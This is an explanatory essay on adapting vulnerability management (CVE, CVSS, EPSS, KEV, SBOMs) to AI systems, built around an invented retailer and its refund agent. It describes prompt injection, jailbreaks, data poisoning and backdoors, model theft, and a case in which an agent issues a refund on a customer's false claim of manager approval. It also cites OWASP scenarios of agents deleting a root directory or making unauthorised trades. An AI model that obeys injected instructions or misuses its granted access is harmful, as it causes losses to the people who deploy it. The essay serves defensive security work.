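# Building a vulnerability assessment programme for AI systems from application security practice

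## How an application vulnerability programme works, and what an AI system adds

Vulnerability management is the continuing work of finding security weaknesses in an organisation's software, deciding which matter, fixing them and checking the fixes. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to breach a system's security. Security teams call any flaw they record a "finding", whether or not it turns out to be a vulnerability. Most organisations that build or run software have some programme for this work, because attackers constantly search widely used software for flaws.

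Many of these organisations now also run AI systems. An AI system is a model together with the code, data, prompts, tools, permissions and infrastructure through which people use it. A security team that has to protect one must decide whether its existing programme is enough, whether the programme needs new parts, or whether AI needs a different process. The answer depends on what the programme does at each stage and on the assumptions behind it, which are easiest to see in a case without AI.

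### One library flaw, from inventory to report

Suppose an online retailer has a website where suppliers log in and upload product photos, which the site resizes with an open-source image library. Suppose also that a researcher discovers that a specially built image makes the library write data outside its own area of memory, which lets an attacker run code on the server. The library's maintainers publish a corrected version. The retailer now has to find out that it is affected and fix the problem. Open Security Architecture's *Vulnerability Management and Patching*, a template for security teams, divides that work into six phases: inventory, scanning, prioritisation, remediation, verification and reporting.

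Inventory comes first, because an organisation can't patch a library it doesn't know it has. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to know which software and versions they run, down to individual packages and libraries. The usual record is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. An SBOM for AI also lists models and datasets. The retailer's developers may never have chosen the image library themselves. It may have arrived inside another package, in which case they would see its name only in the SBOM.

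Scanning covers the code, the running application and the dependencies, with different tools for each. Static analysis tools read the retailer's source code without running it and look for risky patterns. Dynamic tools attack the live website from outside by sending it malformed requests. Dependency scanners compare the list of packages with public lists of known flaws. The dependency scanner is the tool most likely to find the flaw in the image library. The retailer's own code contains only a harmless-looking call to a resize function, and a dynamic test would expose the flaw only if it uploaded the right sort of broken image from a supplier's account. More generally, Open Security Architecture estimates that scans without login credentials miss 30 to 50% of vulnerabilities.

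The dependency scanner reports the flaw by its identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public naming system for disclosed vulnerabilities. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the product's own supplier, assigns the identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The public record must name at least one affected product and should list the fixed versions. Products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier, so if the retailer also uses the image library in a warehouse app, it has two findings under a single CVE. A flaw in code that the retailer wrote for itself and never released should not get a CVE, so it is recorded only as a ticket in the retailer's own records.

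A CVE record must also give the type or cause of the flaw, and the rules recommend using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-built catalogue of weakness types. *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), explains that a CWE identifies a kind of mistake and a CVE identifies one instance of it in one product. The image library's flaw is an out-of-bounds write, CWE-787. Developers can use that label to look for the same mistake elsewhere.

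Before anyone ranks the finding, an analyst triages it, which means checking that it is real and that it applies. The analyst checks whether the site runs an affected version and whether it ever calls the vulnerable function on a file that an outsider supplies. In this case, it does both. Scanners raise false alarms, and Open Security Architecture warns that if 30% of findings are false, teams stop trusting the scanner and ignore everything it reports. Some suppliers publish a machine-readable statement, known as a VEX document, of whether a given CVE affects their product. But according to Open Security Architecture, fewer than 5% of vendors do this, so the analyst usually has to work it out.

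The next job is to decide how soon the finding gets attention. Several public signals can help, and they measure different things.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, manages it. Gomstyn and Jonker, in *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, describe the four groups of metrics in its latest version, 4.0. Base metrics record a flaw's constant properties: whether an attacker can reach it remotely, how complex the attack is, what privileges and user involvement it needs, and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Threat metrics record whether exploit code or real attacks exist. Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score to its circumstances, and supplemental metrics add context, such as danger to human safety, without changing the score. Koscinski,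 Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, give the usual labels: a score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and below 4.0 low.

The environmental adjustment can change a repair deadline considerably. Under version 3.1, which is older but more widely used, a flaw has a base score of 9.8 if an attacker can exploit it easily over the network, without an account or a user's help, and gain full control of the system. The retailer's site accepts photos only from suppliers who have logged in, so the required privileges change from "none" to "low" and the score drops to 8.8, which is high rather than critical. Open Security Architecture suggests repairing critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 48 hours and high ones within 14 days, so this adjustment extends the deadline by 12 days.

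Severity is also only part of risk. CMS's *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a page from the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, cites FIRST's own warning against using CVSS alone to assess risk. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, adds an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. As Koscinski and colleagues explain, a machine-learning model recalculates this estimate daily from data such as the vendor, the age of the flaw, online mentions and the availability of exploit code. EPSS doesn't account for the retailer's defences or how much damage an attack would do.

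CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out three conditions for an entry: the vulnerability has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and affected organisations have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. Failed attacks count as exploitation, even attacks on a decoy machine, but scanning, security research and published demonstration code do not. A finding that appears in the catalogue usually goes to the front of the queue, and CISA (2026) now orders US federal agencies to use listing as one factor when they rank their patching.

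Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision rather than a number. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, and CISA later built its own version for government and critical infrastructure. The analyst works down a decision tree, considering whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker would gain partial or total control, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being depend on the product. The answers lead to one of four outcomes. Track and Track\* both mean repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for Track\*. Attend means repairing it sooner and involving supervisors. Act means repairing it as soon as possible and involving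 the leadership too.

These systems often disagree with one another. Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months, and found very low agreement, including on which flaws were the most pressing. EPSS also did poorly at predicting exploitation. Fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities that later entered the KEV catalogue had ever had an EPSS score above 50% beforehand. The data cover only one vendor's products, so the exact figures may not hold for open-source libraries. Some disagreement is also to be expected, since the systems measure severity, likelihood and urgency separately. Still, the results show that ranking vulnerabilities already required judgement before AI was involved.

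The retailer then chooses among the four responses that NIST describes to the risk from vulnerable software. It could accept the risk, avoid it by switching off photo uploads, or transfer some of it by buying insurance or paying an outside service that does its own patching. It could also mitigate the risk by upgrading the library or adding a safeguard such as a filter on uploaded files. Only a patch, update or upgrade removes the vulnerability completely while leaving the software's functions intact. So the developers download the new version of the library, check that it is authentic, test the site with it, agree a time with the operations team, install it and restart the servers. According to Open Security Architecture, the most common failure is in getting the patch applied, rather than in scanning or ranking, because operations teams remember the patches that caused outages.

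After installing the patch, the team scans the site and uploads the malicious image again. According to NIST, this retest is meant to confirm that the patch is installed and has taken effect. A server that hasn't been restarted can keep running the old library from memory. Monitoring continues afterwards because someone may later roll the site back to an earlier version and reintroduce the flaw.

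Last, the finding enters the figures that managers see. Open Security Architecture regards the mean time to remediate as the most important of these. Its other figures include the share of the inventory that the scanners reach and the number and age of exceptions. An exception is a finding that the organisation has decided not to repair for now. A sufficiently senior risk owner must approve it, and it must be reviewed within 90 days. The risk owner accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a fix or safeguard.

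### What the programme takes for granted

The image library passed through every stage without trouble because it met four assumptions that the programme seldom states.

One is that the flaw sits in a known version of a known product. Dependency scanning compares version numbers, which works because CVE records name affected products and, ideally, fixed versions. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public source of data for that comparison, aimed for years to add a severity score and a product list to every CVE. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not keep up even though they processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Since April 15, 2026, they have prioritised CVEs that meet certain criteria and left the rest in the database without immediate analysis. NIST has also stopped routinely adding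 its own severity score where the CNA has already supplied one. If the image library's CVE falls outside the criteria, the retailer must rely on whatever the CNA wrote.

The programme also assumes that the team can reproduce the flaw. The malicious image always works against the old version and never against the new one, so the team can confirm the repair with one upload before it and one after. If the image worked only on some attempts, a single failed attack after the upgrade would be weak evidence that the repair had worked.

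The software also needs an owner who is responsible for it and able to change it. Open Security Architecture makes it a condition of its template that the organisation know the owners of most of its systems, and lists unclear ownership as a typical challenge. Security staff identify the risk, operations staff install patches, developers look after the application and its libraries, and business leaders decide how much risk to tolerate. A server they all depend on will stay unpatched if none of them takes responsibility for it.

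Finally, the programme's work is meant to end with a patch. CISA describes mitigations as temporary and advises users to move from a workaround to the official patch when one exists. The 90-day limit on exceptions rests on the same idea, that leaving a flaw in place is a delay and someone should keep asking when it will end.

Ordinary software often breaks these assumptions. For example, NIST notes that an organisation may be unable to patch at once because the vendor has not finished the patch or no longer supports the product, or because safety rules require long testing first. Open Security Architecture describes cloud containers that start, serve traffic and disappear before any scanner reaches them. Programmes handle such cases through exceptions, extra safeguards and closer monitoring. Breaking an assumption therefore does not by itself put an AI system outside the programme. How often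 it does so, and whether these measures still work, matter more.

### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, shows a typical business application of a large language model (a model that generates text) as four connected parts: the model, an orchestration library, external data sources and external applications. The orchestration library is ordinary code that assembles the model's input and passes its output to other programs. The data sources include documents, databases and web pages, and the system can operate the external applications, for example to send an email. The system also depends on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model in plain language), the permissions it holds, the servers on which everything runs, and the data and training that produced the model.

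Two common designs join these parts. In retrieval-augmented generation, the application looks up documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. In an agent, the model's output selects a tool, the orchestration code runs it, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. NIST also observes that different organisations often handle data collection, model training, deployment and application development. A company that runs an agent may therefore have built only a small part of it.

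AI systems are software, so they have the usual software flaws, including vulnerable libraries. They also face attacks that depend on how models work, four of which come up very often.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the developer's instructions and outside data reach the model through the same channel. NIST calls the injection direct when the attacker is the system's user, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the system will read later, such as a web page or a shared document. If the system is an agent, injected text can cause it to take actions as well as produce text.

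NIST compares the underlying flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison misleads people about the remedy. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says a model does not inherently distinguish between the two. Training the model to favour commands, or labelling the data, only imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency considers it very possible that no one will ever stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. The NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its powers on the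 outsider's behalf.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer or operator has tried to prevent, such as instructions for causing harm. The attacker is typically the user, who is trying to get around that restriction. Prompt injection can be used to jailbreak a model, but it can also be used for other purposes, such as stealing another customer's data.

Data poisoning means inserting or altering examples in the data from which a model learns, so that the finished model misbehaves. The attacker may plant a backdoor, so that the model seems normal until a particular word or phrase triggers the bad behaviour. NIST notes that developers often assemble training data from lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. In a related attack, model poisoning, the attacker offers developers a ready-made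 model that already contains a backdoor. Adding a false page to the documents that a finished system looks up is a different attack, because it leaves the model unchanged. If the page contains instructions, the attack is indirect prompt injection.

Model theft means obtaining a model, or valuable information about it, without permission. An attacker can copy the model's files from a badly protected server, which is an ordinary break-in. An attacker can also send the model many carefully chosen queries and infer details of its design or internal values from the answers, which NIST calls model extraction.

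### A support agent with three findings

The same invented retailer now launches a customer-support agent. Customers email it about their orders. It reads each message, looks up the order and the relevant policy, then either replies or issues a refund. The retailer's policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery.

| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Reads each email and chooses a reply or an action | The model's provider |
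| System prompt | Gives the model the refund rules and its other standing instructions | The retailer's support team |
| Document store | Holds the policy pages and product manuals that the agent looks up | The retailer's support team |
| Order database | Shows what each customer bought and when it arrived | The retailer's IT department |
| Refund tool | Pays the customer at once, without approval from a member of staff | The retailer's payments team |
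| Orchestration library | Carries text and commands between the model and everything else | Its open-source maintainers, though the retailer's developers choose which version to install |

A few weeks after the launch, the security team has three findings on its list.

Finding 1 is a vulnerability in the orchestration library. It has a CVE identifier, and it lets an attacker run code on the server that hosts the agent. The retailer has an affected version installed.

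In Finding 2, a customer whose order had arrived months earlier emailed the agent an ordinary complaint. It included a sentence saying that a manager had already approved the refund and that the agent must issue it immediately. No manager had approved it, but the agent paid. This is prompt injection, and it is direct because the sender is also the agent's user. All the conventional code in the system worked as its developers intended.

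Finding 3 involves no attacker. Since the provider updated the hosted model, the agent has approved some refunds for orders well past the 30-day limit. These customers asked politely and gave their true delivery dates. The retailer had not changed its code, prompt or permissions, and its staff noticed the problem only when the monthly refund total was higher than usual.

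## Three views on how much of the programme carries over

The retailer's security team knows how to handle Finding 1, because the orchestration library is ordinary software with a CVE identifier and known maintainers. The refund that a customer talked the agent into and the late refunds that involved no attacker are harder to classify. People who work on such problems hold three broad views on how much of the existing programme carries over. The reuse view is that the programme is largely sufficient once it covers AI systems. The extension view is that the existing stages should stay, with added inventory fields, scores and tests. The separate-process view is that AI flaws are so different that processes adapted from cybersecurity will fail. Almost everyone who holds one of these views qualifies it, and the qualifications are often more useful to a security team than the view itself.

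### AI systems as ordinary software

*Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, which Lai and Spring wrote for CISA, states the reuse view most plainly. They argue that because AI "is a type of software system", the accepted practices for designing, testing and running software, including vulnerability management, should govern AI too. They say AI developers should use CVE identifiers, list models and data in SBOMs, and prevent model files from running untrusted code. In their view, AI engineers have too often skipped this work, and the shortcuts will cause them serious problems later.

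Lai and Spring's argument about attackers is stronger than the premise. Someone who wants to change a model's output can craft a special input or break into the underlying system through a known flaw, and attackers already have well-practised methods for break-ins. They therefore hold that AI-specific protection matters mainly when the rest of the system is secure. In the retailer's case, an attacker who uses Finding 1 to run code on the agent's server may be able to call the refund tool directly, without manipulating the model. A team that spent the month rewording the system prompt and left the old library in place would have its priorities wrong.

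This argument is about order, though, and leaves open what to do afterwards. Lai and Spring concede that some security practices will need additions for AI, and that AI-specific problems will remain even after developers adopt all the standard ones. One of their examples is an input that forces a model to misclassify it, which can make a car misbehave or hide an object from security-camera software. They consider this similar in concept to improper input validation, a familiar weakness in which a program fails to check its input, but different in practice. A developer can write a rule that rejects a malformed date, but nobody has a complete rule for rejecting images that will fool a model.

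CISA staff took the same view of testing. Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming* that red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, must fit into the existing framework for evaluating software. In *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, Baksh (2024) quotes them advising evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel" and build on what software security has already learned.

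By October 2025, the CVE Program's working group on AI had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive CVE identifiers, covering problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of saved models. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. If so, most AI flaws are in products with a name, a version and a supplier, which the existing application security programme already examines.

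Finding 2 fits this claim better than it first appears to. The retailer cannot stop the model from mistaking a customer's sentence for an instruction, but it did decide that the refund tool would pay at once, without checking the delivery date or asking a member of staff. A developer could add a date check in conventional code, and the customer's sentence would then no longer trigger the refund. The weakness in the model would remain, however, and could cause trouble with the next tool the retailer connects. The minutes also give no count to support the word "most", and they record a need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The group's statement is good evidence about where to look for flaws, but it does not settle whether the current definitions cover them.

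Before writing for CISA, Spring examined the question in more detail at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They followed such flaws through six services: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. They had no difficulty with coding errors in machine-learning libraries. Their example, a buffer overflow in the widely used TensorFlow library, is much the same sort of mistake as the flaw in the retailer's image library.

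The programme carries over less well to flaws in the learning method itself. CERT/CC had warned in a note that attackers can force wrong answers of their choosing from classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard procedure for training neural networks. Discovery would hardly change, since researchers were already studying such flaws, but almost every later step would. Scanners would probably not recognise affected products, because suppliers rarely reveal their models or algorithms, so staff would have to mark up the asset list largely by hand. No supplier owns gradient descent, so nobody has a clear duty to repair it. The researchers also knew of no secure way to train a model with it, so an organisation could know exactly which of its systems were vulnerable and still have no fix to install.

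Spring and colleagues also tried to score the flaw with CVSS. An attacker could plausibly exploit it over a network, automatically, without an account or a user's help. Because the affected model might be driving a car, they had to include a crash among the reasonable worst cases, which brought the score to 10.0, the maximum. They thought this was inconsistent with the scores of other vulnerabilities and suspected that CVSS was at fault. But part of the difficulty was that they were scoring an algorithm that anyone might use for any purpose. The worst case for the retailer's agent is much more limited, because the agent can only do what its tools and permissions allow. This lends some support to the working group's focus on applications.

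CERT/CC now handles AI flaws through its existing disclosure process. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review reports submitted through a new platform, FLARE-AI, arrange disclosure with affected suppliers where warranted, and can issue CVE identifiers. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says this ability to reach everyone affected is what traditional cybersecurity contributes. But McIlvenny does not support full reuse either, saying that AI researchers should learn from the security field and "change it where it needs to be changed".

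### New parts for the same stages

The extension view also starts from the premise that AI systems are software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) reasons that SBOMs therefore remain valid for them, and its experts worked from August 2025 to February 2026 to agree on what an SBOM for AI should add. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note on the result, explains that the new elements supplement the general ones rather than replace them. The retailer would keep its existing list of packages.

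*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the practical purpose of an SBOM as helping organisations trace a system's components so that they can respond faster to vulnerabilities. That is plausible for Finding 3, where the team must first learn which version of the model it was using and when that changed. An SBOM would only shorten the search, though, because it could show that the provider had replaced the model but not why the new version approves late refunds.

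OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web security risks, goes further with AIVSS. It argues that agents, unlike earlier AI applications, run continuously, pursue goals over time and act directly on other systems, and that existing application security does not fully address many of the resulting risks. AIVSS still starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for what the agent can do.

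If the sentence from Finding 2 reaches a chatbot that can only answer questions, the chatbot wrongly promises a refund and a member of staff has to apologise. If the same model can draft refunds for approval, an employee spends a minute checking each attempt. The retailer's actual tool pays immediately, so if the customer posts the sentence on a forum and 400 people each use it to reclaim €60, the agent pays out €24,000, perhaps overnight. The model makes the same mistake in every case, so a score based only on the mistake would be the same for all three.

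A defender of the reuse view could reply that CVSS already lets an organisation adjust a score to its circumstances, and that SSVC already accounts for whether attackers can automate an attack and how much control they would gain. The retailer could capture a good part of the difference with those tools. OWASP's better examples involve agents that stay within their permissions. In one scenario, someone tells an agent to clear a cache and it deletes the system's root directory, using a valid command it was permitted to run. In another, a trading agent misreads an instruction and makes unauthorised high-risk trades, and staff have to disconnect it from the network because it has no independent off switch. A conventional severity score measures what an attacker gains by exploiting a flaw, so it is less useful when the harm comes from an agent misusing access that its owner deliberately gave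 it.

These are illustrations, not incidents, although OWASP's references include a December 2025 report in The Register that a Google coding platform deleted an entire drive. OWASP ranks its ten core risks by experts' opinion of their severity, not by how often they occur. It also acknowledges that agentic AI has no generally accepted definition. Its material makes a good case for recording each agent's tools and permissions and letting that record affect priority, but a weaker case for any particular number.

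The way flaws are repaired may need to change more than the way they are scored. Some years ago, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ordinary vulnerabilities with those in machine learning. It found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and make the system perform worse. Suppliers may therefore leave a system vulnerable, and more of the security decisions then fall to its users. A flaw may also affect only one customer's adapted version of a model. CSET concluded that disclosures should emphasise safeguards over patches and should inform users as well as suppliers. It also judged that attacks on machine learning were brittle and often failed in realistic conditions. That judgement has held up poorly, because CSET had in mind obstacles such as changing light or noisy data, whereas prompt injection needs only ordinary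 language.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of established cyber red teaming, and reaches a similar position on repair. It keeps the familiar cycle of finding, disclosing and repairing flaws, but with lower expectations for repair, because many of the best-known AI flaws have no known fix. For example, researchers have studied images that deceive classifiers for more than a decade and have made little progress against them. The paper therefore recommends that testers and system owners assess the wider effects of flaws they cannot patch, test assumptions about secure design earlier, and document remedies other than patches.

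### The case for a separate process

In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue that adapting existing processes for AI security reporting is "doomed to fail". Some of them know cybersecurity from working at IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

Their main subject is reporting, meaning how organisations share information about attacks on AI systems so that others can learn from them. An internal programme has the narrower job of finding and dealing with flaws in systems that the organisation runs. An argument can therefore be right about public reporting but apply only weakly to the retailer's internal programme.

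Secrecy can make vulnerabilities in AI systems harder to report. Bieringer and colleagues point out that CVE and CWE refer to publicly available software, whose vulnerable part people can share and inspect. Companies usually keep their models and training data confidential, partly because disclosure could weaken their legal protection. A company may therefore be unable to include the evidence in a report, and its readers may be unable to reproduce the attack. One workaround is to identify the underlying cause and demonstrate it on a different, public model. For example, if a string of text makes one language model repeat sensitive training data, other suppliers can test whether similar strings work on theirs. This depends on identifying the cause correctly, which the researchers accept may be difficult or impossible.

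Secrecy is much less of a problem for the retailer. The retailer has the customer's email, the system prompt and the agent's logs, and it can send the same email to a test copy of the agent. It cannot look inside the hosted model, so it may never learn why the update led to Finding 3. But organisations have long run commercial software whose code they cannot read. They test it from outside and ask the supplier questions.

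Bieringer and colleagues also argue that attacks on AI tend to work across models. An evasion attack, which alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output, may affect almost any model, so a record that one more model is potentially vulnerable adds little. Reports should instead show which weaknesses attackers actually exploit. That would be a considerable change for CVE, but CISA's KEV catalogue already records exploitation, although only for vulnerabilities that have a CVE identifier and a clear remedy.

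Flaws that many products share also predate AI. Spring and colleagues observe that a flaw in a communications protocol affects every product that implements it, and that the CVE rules they examined give such a flaw a single identifier when there is no secure way to use the protocol. A standards body can revise a protocol, but nobody has that role for all language models. Still, the general fact that models are open to prompt injection is of limited use to the retailer's team. The team needs to know which of its systems combine a model with text from strangers and a tool that can do damage, and it can record that in an ordinary inventory.

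The expected number of incidents is another concern. Unlike a bug, which stays in the code until someone fixes it, an attack on a model may exist only in a particular query, and there are often dozens or even hundreds of ways to compute a harmful change to an input. Companies now respond to a serious disclosure by bringing together engineers, security staff, lawyers and communications teams. Bieringer and colleagues doubt that this slow procedure could cope with AI incidents, although they acknowledge that ordinary cybersecurity incidents are still more common. They want reports that are simple to file and that computers can process. An internal team has an easier solution, which is to open one finding for the refund trick and attach each new wording to it.

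Bieringer and colleagues' point about repair is harder for the retailer to avoid, because it can keep Finding 2 entirely private and still have no patch for the model. Coordinated disclosure normally gives a supplier an agreed period to fix a flaw before the details become public. If the supplier has no fix, the waiting period loses much of its purpose. They propose "disclosure datasets" instead, in which organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. Providers would have time to restrict access and could use the inputs to strengthen their next versions.

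Unclear ownership also affects both settings. Bieringer and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to assume security is another team's responsibility, and expect AI to make this worse. It is often unclear when the AI team or the security team should act. The model and its data may come from other companies. The cause of a flaw may lie in the data, the model's internal values or the code, and it may be impossible to prove which.

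Finding 3 is a fair example. The provider updated the model, the support team wrote the prompt, and the payments team runs a tool that pays refunds without checking the date. Any of them could blame another. Still, someone can take charge of the response before the cause is known. The payments team can restrict the refund tool even if the retailer never finds out why the model's refund decisions became more generous. The researchers' remedies are also fairly conventional: exact version numbers for models and data, and a bill of materials to help trace a flaw through the supply chain.

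Finally, they think a useful report on an AI incident must contain much more than a CVE record. They would include the model's exact version, architecture and training procedure, the origin of its components, its intended and actual uses, how long it has been in service, its safeguards, and the access the attacker needed. Context matters because a vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but nearly harmless at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. A report should also trace the attacker's steps, because a company that records only "model stolen", and not whether the attacker copied the file or queried the model, may fix the wrong weakness.

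Much of that detail is meant to help outsiders judge whether an attack would work on their own systems. The retailer's staff already know where their agent runs and what it is for, so they need less of it. They should still record the model version, the full input and each tool call, since Finding 2 is almost impossible to investigate without them. Bieringer and colleagues admit there is little experience of what the minimum set of information should be.

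They expect agents to make most of these problems worse. An agent may reach a state that triggers harmful output without a new malicious input, and flaws are even harder to trace to their source when an agent contains several models. To their knowledge, no existing reporting procedure records enough about an agent's environment for others to reproduce a vulnerability.

Even so, the paper does not fully support its slogan. Bieringer and colleagues accept that CVE can be relevant to machine-learning models, citing a TensorFlow flaw. They reuse bills of materials from software practice and model cards (structured descriptions of a model) from AI practice. They also call it "undetermined" whether gradual adaptation of cybersecurity reporting could cope with AI incidents, which is hard to reconcile with "doomed to fail". Their evidence supports the more limited conclusion that today's public reporting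 system would handle AI incidents badly without changes.

### A trusted third party, and flaws outside security

Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent organisation to run AI security reporting. Companies would send it their reports on weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents, including details they could not publish. If a company demonstrated a flaw on a substitute model, the organisation would verify that the demonstration was faithful without revealing the original model. It would publish sensitive information in aggregate or not at all, and could give researchers controlled access to what it withheld. Regular audits would help it earn trust.

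They considered a government body, but note that federal funding for the CVE Program, which is run by the US non-profit MITRE, nearly ran out in 2025. They also considered insurers, who would have a legitimate interest in the data, but again preferred an independent party. They do not explain who would pay for it. For an organisation like the retailer, such a body would mainly provide warnings about attacks on similar agents, and would not take over any stage of the internal programme.

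The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) outlines an exchange through which organisations could learn confidentially from AI security incidents. It was still a request for comments in August 2026, so it is evidence of demand for such an exchange but not yet of results.

Another group of researchers wants reporting to extend beyond security. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue that people report algorithmic flaws largely ad hoc. They propose a disclosure process designed for machine learning. According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants in a 2024 workshop on third-party AI evaluation called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing findings. McIlvenny co-wrote a paper that followed, and those ideas led to FLARE-AI.

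*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI as a way for anyone to report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. It is meant to address the fact that people often report a flaw to only one company even when it affects everyone. The reporter fills in a form whose questions depend on the type of flaw, and can send the resulting machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

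*FLARE-AI* (2026), the accompanying paper, surveys 12 existing reporting systems and draws on advice from 49 experts in 32 organisations. It identifies recurring difficulties with finding the right channel, deciding what is in scope, collecting the right information, coordinating the recipients, and guiding people through strict-liability cases, in which the law may punish someone regardless of intent. Its model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which it traces back three decades and credits with much faster patches for ordinary software.

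FLARE-AI complicates the separate-process view because it offers two things that Bieringer and colleagues ask for, machine-readable reports and a way to reach everyone concerned, while also passing some reports to CERT/CC's existing process. But when it launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. It shows that AI flaw reporting can be connected to cybersecurity, but not yet that flaws are fixed sooner as a result.

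Whether reporting should extend beyond security is a separate issue, and Finding 3 depends on it. A programme that records only what an attacker could exploit might reject the late refunds, although they cost the retailer money. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) gives some reason to accept a wider range of reports. It found that vendors and researchers concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents it examined involved the safety of a system's content. Such counts may be skewed towards content problems, because harmful text is easier for the public to notice than a quiet theft of data, and Bieringer and colleagues found that five of nine incident collections relied on public material such as research papers and news reports.

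### Where the views part

Under all three views, the retailer handles the orchestration library through its existing programme. The views differ on the other two findings, at five stages.

Nobody disputes that the retailer should list its model in its inventory. Lai and Spring would put models and data in the SBOM, the G7 group specifies what to say about them, and Bieringer and colleagues also want a record of how people use the system. The disagreement is over how much of this a team needs before it can act. A version number would be enough to connect Finding 3 with the provider's update, but not to trace a poisoned dataset.

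Defining a finding means deciding whether it requires an attacker and what counts as a single finding. The first decision determines whether Finding 3 belongs on the security team's list. For the second, the refund trick could be counted as one finding, as a separate finding for each wording that works, or as another example of a weakness that all language models share.

Spring and Bawa would keep AI red teaming within existing evaluation practice. Bieringer and colleagues stress that testers face a potentially infinite number of inputs and should use records of real attacks to choose among them. The retailer must also decide how many times to send the same email, because an agent that refuses once may pay on the next attempt.

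People disagree about how to rank vulnerabilities in AI systems. The same injected sentence might be low priority in a chatbot and urgent in the refund agent. Some people think CVSS and SSVC can express that difference if the results are adjusted for circumstances. Others want the agent's tools and autonomy to count separately, and think the retailer needs something like AIVSS to do that.

The practical difference between the views is greatest for repair. If the working group is right about applications, developers can remove much of the danger with ordinary code around the model. CSET and Bieringer and colleagues expect the underlying weakness to persist, so the retailer must decide when it may close a finding whose cause remains.

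## What the asset inventory must list

Every later stage of the programme works from the inventory. Nobody will test the retailer's support agent if the inventory leaves it out, and an entry that gives only the agent's name won't show which team to call when the refund tool pays the wrong person. A conventional inventory names servers, applications and their owners, and links each application to an SBOM. An AI system needs more than this, and how much more depends on what an SBOM already covers.

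### What an ordinary SBOM records

The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the agency published in July 2026 with partners from 13 other countries. It lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, when, and with what tool. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, dependencies, hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file, so two files with different hashes are different files.

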